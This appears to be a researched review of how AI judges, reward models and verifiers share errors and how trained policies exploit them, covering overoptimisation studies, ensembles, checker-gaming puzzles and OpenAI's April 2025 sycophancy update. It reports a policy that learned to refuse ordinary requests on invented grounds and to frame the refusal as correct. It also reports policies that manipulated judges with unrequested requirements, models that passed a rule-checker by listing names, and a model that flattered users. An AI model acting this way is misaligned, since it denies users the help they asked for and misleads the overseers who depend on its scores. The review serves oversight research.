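*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of nine AI judges provides. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct.

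The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one pair. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would be if its members erred independently. The simulation divides the pairs into three levels of difficulty, according to how much the human labellers disagreed. It then draws each judge's vote independently, based on that judge's record at that level. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, while the real panel was right 72.0% of the time. The table adds three other tests, the last of which involves choosing the better of two answers.

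| Test | Effective number of judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs, main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (more plausible explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (better answer) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

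The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time, but a developer would need correct labels to identify that judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries* had reported better results for panels. Kohli attributes the difference to the paper comparing panels with an average judge, which a panel can beat while still losing to its best member.

Asking the judges to reason step by step did not make them more independent. On the main test, it lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Removing only random slips would also have left the remaining errors more correlated, but it should have raised accuracy. Kohli concludes that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. Raising the randomness setting, rewording the prompt and reversing the order of the labels all left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.17. The judges were mostly general chat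 models prompted to reason, so the result may not hold for current models trained to reason at length.

Changing how the votes were combined helped little. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the panel's score to 72.2%. Dawid–Skene, a standard method that estimates each voter's reliability without correct labels, lowered it to 70.7%, presumably because it treats agreement as a sign of reliability.

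Choosing judges from different families did not make their errors independent either. The average error correlation was 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs all consisted of judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of judges to 1.93.

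### Disputed labels and human panels

The most common human label is not always correct. Suppose people are asked whether "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" implies "A musician is performing for an audience." Some will say yes, while others will object that the hall might be empty. If 51 of 100 people choose one label and 49 the other, a judge that sides with the 49 has hardly made a mistake, and several judges that do so have not shown that they share a blind spot.

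Such items affected Kohli's results. Of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of pairs on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the labellers had given the panel's "wrong" answer. The 94% prediction is also too demanding a standard, because pairs within one level of difficulty still vary in how hard they are, and any group of careful readers would tend to miss the hardest ones together.

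Ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation, though. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the labellers agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. On RewardBench, whose labels don't depend on a vote, they were equivalent to 1.99.

For comparison, Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters on the three sentence tests. By the same formula, their errors have a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. However, Kohli drew the ten labels for each item at random from the pool of 100 rather than tracking individual people, and the same pool had set the correct label. Careless slips also lower the correlation without improving anyone's judgment. The comparison suggests that people's errors are more independent than the models' errors, but it does not establish by how much.

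*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fairer test for AI judges of software engineering work. The test groups items by how much the human raters agree. Within each group, it compares the judge with a human rater whose label is held out.

Forecasting questions avoid disputed labels because the outcome shows which answer was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception, so some of the 0.77 reflects how unpredictable the events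 were.

### A correlated panel can still be useful

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used a larger panel at Amazon to check labels on 12,726 product descriptions. A judge had to decide, for example, whether the text of a listing supported the claim that a laptop stand was silver. Seven models from different families each judged every product with three prompts, giving 21 judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

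No single judge did better than the panel. With only three votes, three families with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, while one family with three prompts reached 89.9%.

The panel agreed with 95.0% of the final labels, but this overstates its accuracy. When the panel's majority agreed with the label that the generating program had assigned, Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without human review. An expert decided the 1,416 cases in which the two differed, and sided with the panel in 786. An audit of 400 accepted labels overturned 12. If that error rate holds for all the accepted labels, the panel's accuracy was about 93%, compared with about 90.5% for the original labels. The panel achieved this improvement even though it was equivalent to fewer than three independent judges.

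Unanimous votes were also more reliable here than in Kohli's main test. The audit included 100 unanimous votes and overturned none. It is usually easier to tell whether a product text mentions a colour than whether one sentence implies another.

### When every model is wrong

The effective number of judges depends only on correlations between pairs, which do not determine how often all the judges on a panel are wrong together. Suppose judges A, B and C assess four equally common types of item. All three are wrong on the first type, and a different judge is wrong alone on each of the other three. Each judge is then wrong on half the items, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as independence would predict. All three are also wrong together on a quarter of the items. Now suppose instead that no judge is wrong on the first type and a different pair is wrong on each of the others. The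 individual and pairwise error rates are the same, but at least one judge is always right.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all failed on the same mathematics problem. This happened on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations between the models predicted that it would happen on 2.1%. The models were solving problems rather than judging answers. Errors in the answer key or the grading program could account for some of the 17 cases.

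The question format also mattered. When 79 difficult science questions were multiple choice, at least one model answered each of them correctly. When the same questions required a written answer, every model failed on ten of them. Part of the difference must be luck, since if enough models guess among four options, at least one will pick the right answer. A judge that only accepts or rejects an answer is even more likely to be right by luck, so when a single judge on a panel rejects a flawed answer, that does not prove it identified the flaw.

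### False agreement

Oversight often involves just two models, one that produces or checks a claim and another that checks it again. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies false agreement, in which two overseers both accept the same false claim.

Consider only false claims. Let E₁ be 1 when the first overseer accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, with average p₁, and define E₂ and p₂ in the same way for the second. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both accept the claim, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA. The covariance of the two errors is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, FA − p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

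FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose that two overseers from the same family each accept 20% of false claims and that their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time (0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16). Replacing the second overseer with an equally accurate one from another family, whose errors have a correlation of 0.26 with the first's, lowers this false agreement to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, false agreement is 9.5%, so nearly all of the benefit is lost. A replacement from the original family that accepts only 15% would lower it to 8.1%.

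Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for 15 open models from five families, using true and false claims from five datasets. They used two methods to infer whether a model treated a claim as true. One used the probability the model gave to answering "Yes", and the other used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They compared the families using two kinds of probe.

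With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they shared a family.

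This is partly because two of the five families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in mixed pairs, where their errors offset the lower correlation. Without them, mixed pairs had a false-agreement rate about one point lower with the first kind of probe and no lower with the second.

Accuracy made a clearer difference. When the "Yes" threshold was set so that outputs and probes accepted the same number of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for the outputs and 9.1% for the first kind of probe. Nearly all of the drop came from p₁p₂, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The models ran with reasoning mode off, so the experiment doesn't show whether longer thinking would lower the error rates, the correlation or both.

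### Finding shared errors without labels

Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Gorbett and colleagues detect some of these errors by adding a logical constraint. They pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, and present the two separately. Exactly one is true, so an overseer that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two overseers each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and researchers can detect this without knowing which claim is false.

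Gorbett and colleagues use the term "consistency floor" for the share of pairs in which two overseers both accept the true claim and the false one. It is a lower limit on false agreement, the share in which both accept the false claim. Suppose two overseers both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the floor is 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one overseer rejected the true claim, so the floor does not count them.

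The models tended to answer "Yes" too often in their outputs, which produces many contradictions. With this bias corrected, the floor detected 30% to 78% of the false agreement between outputs, depending on the dataset. For probes, it detected 5% to 77%. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the agreement between a typical pair of models' outputs was false, but the floor could guarantee only that at least 2% to 11% was.

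A low floor is therefore weak evidence of safety. Longer reasoning might well stop a judge from contradicting itself about simple opposites, but if the judge then consistently chose the wrong one, the floor would fall while the shared error remained.

### When a judge from another family helps

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results for mixing model families. They tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, with judges that reasoned before accepting or rejecting a solution. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the solutions that a judge accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

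Gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions, slightly larger within a family and largest across families. Judges accepted more wrong solutions when the solver's solutions were more similar to their own. Training in reasoning made the Qwen models better at judging other families' solutions but worse at judging their own. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 1% to 2% of those by the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. The mistakes left in Qwen3's solutions have therefore often survived one check by the same model, which leaves fewer for a second check to find.

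The results differ partly because Lu and colleagues' judges read solutions written by another model, while Gorbett and colleagues used a fixed list of claims. A model's wrong answers are by definition ones it accepted, and a closely related model may accept them too. Gorbett and colleagues expect errors to be more correlated when models judge solutions written by another model, but did not test this.

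The two studies also use different denominators. In the worked example, changing families lowers the rate of false agreement across all false claims by only 1.6 percentage points. But it lowers the share of the first overseer's mistakes that the second also misses from 49% to 41%. A developer who wants to catch one model's errors would consider that reduction worthwhile.

Differences in ability probably also explain some of the cross-family gain. The models that a strong judge checks from other families are often weaker, with mistakes that are easier to spot and solutions that look less like the judge's own. The experiment does not fully separate this effect from the effect of independence.

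Chen compared models of similar accuracy and found that combining the answers of three different models beat combining three samples from the best of them by 2.7 points on average. On a mathematics test, where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. Chen also tested every possible trio from 15 models of unequal quality. On average, a trio's majority vote scored lower than its best member, by 2 points on an easier set of questions and 10 points on a harder one.

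Switching to a judge from another model family is therefore most likely to help when the new judge is at least as accurate as the old one and is checking another model's work. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains in mathematics and logic, where a judge can check the steps, and smaller gains on questions of fact, where the judge needs much the same knowledge as the solver.

### Errors in one direction

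Judges can also make the same mistakes because they all accept too much. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge it. Experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from five of the models, and labels for a sixth already existed. Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, such as a hint about a line of code that did not exist.

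Overall accuracy didn't show how often judges accepted invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of the valid feedback and rejects 25% of the invalid feedback is right 90.7% of the time, while one that accepts everything is right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also rejected the most valid feedback, 16.2%.

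Majority voting could not correct this. It caught only 19.2% of the invalid items, since most judges were wrong on most of them. Using judges from different model families also offers limited protection. If two judges each accept 75% of invalid items, at least half of the invalid items must be ones they both accept, however different their mistakes are.

Changing the voting rule helped a little. Rejecting an item whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback while accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

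Their most accurate method uses such labels to estimate each judge's two error rates and then corrects for them. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback. If a share g of a new model's feedback is valid, the judge will accept 0.96g + 0.75(1 − g) of it. If the judge accepts 93%, g is 0.18/0.21, or about 86%. With labels for five models, the method estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule. The method assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next. It corrects only the overall estimate, so the judge would still approve the same misleading hints.

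## Training runs that optimise against a judge

Correcting for a judge's error rates, as Jain and colleagues did, works only while those rates stay the same, and training a model against the judge changes them. The model learns to produce more of whatever the judge overrates, so an error that was rare before training can become the main one. When the score rises because of flaws in the reward while the work gets no better, this is called reward hacking.

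Suppose a judge grades everything correctly except one kind of empty reply, which it gives full marks. Before training, one in a thousand of the policy's answers is such a reply, so the judge would be 99.9% accurate on a benchmark built from those answers. If each round of training doubles the odds of the empty reply, it makes up about half of the answers after ten rounds, and the judge is wrong about half the time.

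Benchmarks can also measure a kind of agreement that training doesn't use. In GRPO, a common training method, the policy writes several answers to one prompt and is trained on how far each answer's score lies above or below the group's average. Scores that only reflect which prompts generally get better answers therefore don't help. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer captured just 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

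GPT-5 did poorly partly because it used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs tied. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two answers directly raised the share of improvement captured from 21% to 61%, though 500 easy pairs in the set inflated the results. Landesberg measured selection rather than training, but GRPO also depends on score differences between answers to the same prompt.

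### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a policy's real quality changes as training raises its score from a reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

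They optimised with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy, and with best-of-n, in which the unchanged policy writes n answers and the smaller reward model picks one. They measured the amount of optimisation by the distance d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the optimised answers and that of the original policy's answers. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

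The gold score starts at zero and follows a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α measures how much early optimisation helps, and β measures how strongly further optimisation pulls the score down. The formulas peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. With 22,000 answers, d is 3 and the gain is a quarter below its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

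The fall after the peak matters here because ordinary noise would not cause it. Suppose a reward model's score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise averages zero. If an answer scores x points above average, its true quality is expected to be above average by

x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, half of the extra score is real. Harder optimisation would then improve the answers by less than the score rises, but it would never make them worse. The gold score did fall, so something other than this kind of noise must have contributed. Gao and colleagues mainly blame how reward models behave on answers unlike their training examples. If longer answers were always better in those examples, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Averaging repeated scores would not correct that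 error.

Larger reward models helped. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the reward model grew, while β shrank, which makes the peak later and higher. More preference data also helped, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for it. A penalty for moving away from the original policy only had the same effect as stopping early. These experiments did not test longer thinking, because the reward models output a number without any reasoning.

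*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

### Ensembles that share their errors

Averaging several reward models is a natural defence, since a bad answer then scores highly only if most of them overrate it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this at Google in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds. For a given task and model size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data (standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points).

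The differences between the reward models appeared when one of them selected answers. Reward models built on other copies of T5 scored those answers much lower than the selecting model did. Reward models built on the same copy as the selecting model also tended to overrate the answers, so their scores were less useful for detecting its mistakes.

An ensemble of five reward models therefore worked better when each member came from a different copy. On summaries of Reddit posts, the answers chosen by such an ensemble beat the original policy's answers in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for five reward models from one copy and 85.3% for a single reward model.

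Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all members of the ensemble shared. In the preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of answers were in list format, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so comparing the two groups would not have predicted this increase. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded general quality. When it rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

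Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy far from the preference data, to answers on which all the reward models err in the same direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a matching proof that if an ensemble's average reward is biased, optimisation converges on the policy that the biased reward favours. Using five times as much scoring protected the policy from the errors of individual reward models, but not from the errors they shared.

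### Reasoning judges in training

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with modern judges. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained small Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce its scores, using about 164,000 examples. Some of these judges gave the score directly. Others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then improved through reinforcement learning.

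Each judge then supplied the only reward for training up to three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B). Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, or about 120 hours, and running the reasoning judges took as many machines as training the policies. Liu and colleagues compared the training judge's scores with those from gpt-oss-120b on 1,000 separate prompts.

The policies trained against non-reasoning judges all ended in severe reward hacking. Most of them reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, as in the 2022 experiment, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the original policy did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

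Policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters was too weak, and policies trained against it eventually got worse.

The table compares several of the judges. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

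| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' results under gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, given grading criteria | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort (43 tokens) | 79.9 | Reward hacking, worse than at medium effort |
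| 8B, reasoning, medium effort (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but on average below high effort |
| 4B, reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | Scores keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning, high effort (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Scores keep rising |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set was a poor guide to the results of training against that judge. The judge with grading criteria had the highest agreement, but policies trained against it still exploited it. The 4B reasoning judge at high effort had almost four points lower agreement, but policies trained against it scored far better when graded by gpt-oss-120b.

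More effort appears to have helped, but the high-effort judge also had much more of the gold judge's reasoning to learn from. Liu and colleagues trained a separate judge for each effort level, using reasoning that the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, had written at that level. Judges trained without this imitation stage also reasoned, but their policies exploited them much as they exploited judges that did not reason. An untrained Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on produced very little improvement. Longer thinking seems to have helped mainly when the judge had learned to reason like the gold judge.

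### What the rising scores were worth

The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge learned to decline ordinary requests on invented grounds and to add text that presented the refusal as the correct response. Liu and colleagues found this pattern consistently in the roughly 100 outputs they inspected, and gpt-oss-120b gave such outputs high scores.

The judge's instructions already told it to give very low marks to answers crafted to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this formula, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

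The formula also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On its creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but it scored only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. It too had learned to manipulate the judge, in part by adding requirements the user had never made. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as genuine and mark the other answer down for missing them.

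An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 had not become a better writer than Gemini 2.5. The Qwen policies did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

If the gold judge's score falls while the training judge's score rises, the policy has exploited a difference between the two judges. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found an error that the two judges share. Shared errors were especially likely in this experiment because the training judge had learned from the gold judge's own reasoning. Liu and colleagues see that reasoning as finer-grained supervision that made the small judges more effective. It may equally have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses, leading both judges to overrate the same outputs. Both could be true, and gpt-oss-120b's scores are not enough to distinguish the two effects.

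A second AI judge is only a partial remedy. GPT-4.1 differs from gpt-oss-120b in many ways, but OpenAI developed both, so GPT-4.1's failure does not show how widely the formula would work. A similar problem arose in 2023 experiments at Google, where Eisenstein and colleagues checked their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with PaLM 2, which had not seen those preferences. They found more reward hacking with PaLM 2. Gao and colleagues had also warned that a gold model leaves out one source of failure, the gap between the labels and what people really want.

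Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem, because researchers can measure both how much the judges help and how much they miss. Afrin and Shihab had a small model write 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and used panels of up to five judges to choose one. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on about 37% of the 120 test problems, but the answer with the highest average score from all five judges was correct on only 10%. The full panel's success rate was 2.8 percentage points higher than the average for single judges, and none of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than a plain average.

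Essays and advice have no answer key, so someone has to read the outputs. Anyone who read a few of the Llama policy's refusals would have seen the problem at once. With extra reasoning by the judge, the gold score no longer fell, which removed the visible sign of reward hacking, but the policy still did not do what users asked.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A judge can have many flaws, and a policy may exploit only one of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked whether a developer could predict which one. In their experiments, AI judges compared a policy's answers to mathematics problems with reference answers. Some judges accept answers that contain no solution, such as meaningless symbols or a bare claim to be correct. The experiments covered 14 such patterns.

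Their prediction rests on a simple idea: training can strengthen a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. If the policy writes N answers per training step, produces the pattern with probability p, and the judge accepts it with probability f, the expected number of rewarded cases per step is

exposure = N · p · f.

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and gets past the judge half the time has an exposure of 5.1, meaning it gets past the judge an average of 5.1 times per step. A pattern that appears in 1% of answers and gets past the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. The second is the judge's worse flaw, but the policy will probably exploit the first one sooner because it gets past the judge more often per step.

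The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore added them to the examples that the policy learned from before the main training, each at a share between 0.3% and 4%, and recorded each pattern's exposure before training began.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2. Six further runs had just two added patterns, chosen so that one had higher exposure and the other ranked higher on one of exposure's two factors. In all six, the policy first exploited the pattern with higher exposure.

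Exposure predicts which pattern a policy exploits first, but not necessarily which it exploits last. In three of these six runs, the other pattern, which the judge accepted more often, later replaced it. Blocking a known flaw with a fixed rule gave limited protection. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that a policy had exploited first and repeated the run, the policy exploited a different one, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

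All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, and the arithmetic of GRPO explains why. The method divides each answer's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of eight answers, each accepted answer receives a weight of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

An accepted answer has a weight of about 2.5 when the judge accepts one answer in eight, and about 0.5 when it accepts six in eight. On a hard problem, an empty answer that gets past the judge is often the only one rewarded, so it has a much larger effect on the policy than it would on an easier problem.

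More accurate or larger judges could still accept empty answers. One small model trained to verify answers was more accurate than the model it was built on (0.979 against 0.933), but it also accepted more empty answers. On hard problems, the policy exploited the trained verifier in all three runs and the base model in one of three. xVerify, a specialised checker with half a billion parameters, accepted almost no empty answers, and no policy exploited it. Qwen3.6-35B, a general model from 2026 that is about 70 times as large, accepted one meaningless answer on 84.7% of the problems. Qwen3.8-27B did not accept that answer on any problem, so this kind of flaw can disappear between releases.

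Lyu and colleagues did not vary how long the judges thought, and Qwen3.6 ran with its thinking mode off. Their formula implies that longer thinking would help to the extent that it lowered the judge's acceptance rate for patterns the policy produces. Repeated judging would help little on problems where the judge accepts the pattern nearly every time. The experiments also used one small policy, known patterns, and deliberately raised shares. A larger policy may find a pattern that researchers don't know about, and they could not calculate the exposure to it.

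### Satisfying a checker without learning the rule

Overseers that are not language models can also have exploitable flaws. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies puzzles in which a program checks the answer. Each puzzle describes several trains, including which ones go east. The model has to find a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The program checks only whether the rule gives the right direction for those trains, so a model can pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one.

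To detect this, Helff and colleagues checked each answer on the original puzzle, then again with every train and car renamed. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models took no shortcuts, while the GPT-5 models and Olmo 3 took many. Helff and colleagues link the difference to the second group's training with automatically checked rewards. They found 458 shortcuts in the harder half of the puzzles and 40 in the easier half. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

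Here the model being overseen did the extra thinking. It may have used it to find a way past the checker, as Helff and colleagues suggest. But an answer counts as a shortcut only if it passes the first check, so some of the increase may have arisen because the model at low effort more often failed to produce an answer that passed.

A training experiment by Helff and colleagues gives clearer evidence about the cause. They trained two identical models in the same way, except that one was rewarded using the original check and the other using the check on renamed trains. A gap between the two measures opened midway through training and kept growing in the first model, but stayed near zero in the second. Rerunning the original check would have given the same verdict every time. The second check took very little computing, and it worked because it tested something the first did not. The study covers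 only one kind of puzzle, and few tasks have a test that separates real solutions from shortcuts so clearly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Reward problems have also affected models in public use. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

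OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with the update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the causes.

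The model went through several checks before its release:

- Automated evaluations, including those of its behaviour, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly name sycophancy.
- No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, even though people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time.

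OpenAI released the update because users in a trial had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a weak check for this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged.

In its account, OpenAI does not say how much computing its automated graders used, so the case does not show whether longer thinking would have helped. Running the existing tests on ten times as many conversations would have made their results more precise, but none of them was designed to measure sycophancy. OpenAI said it would add an evaluation for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.
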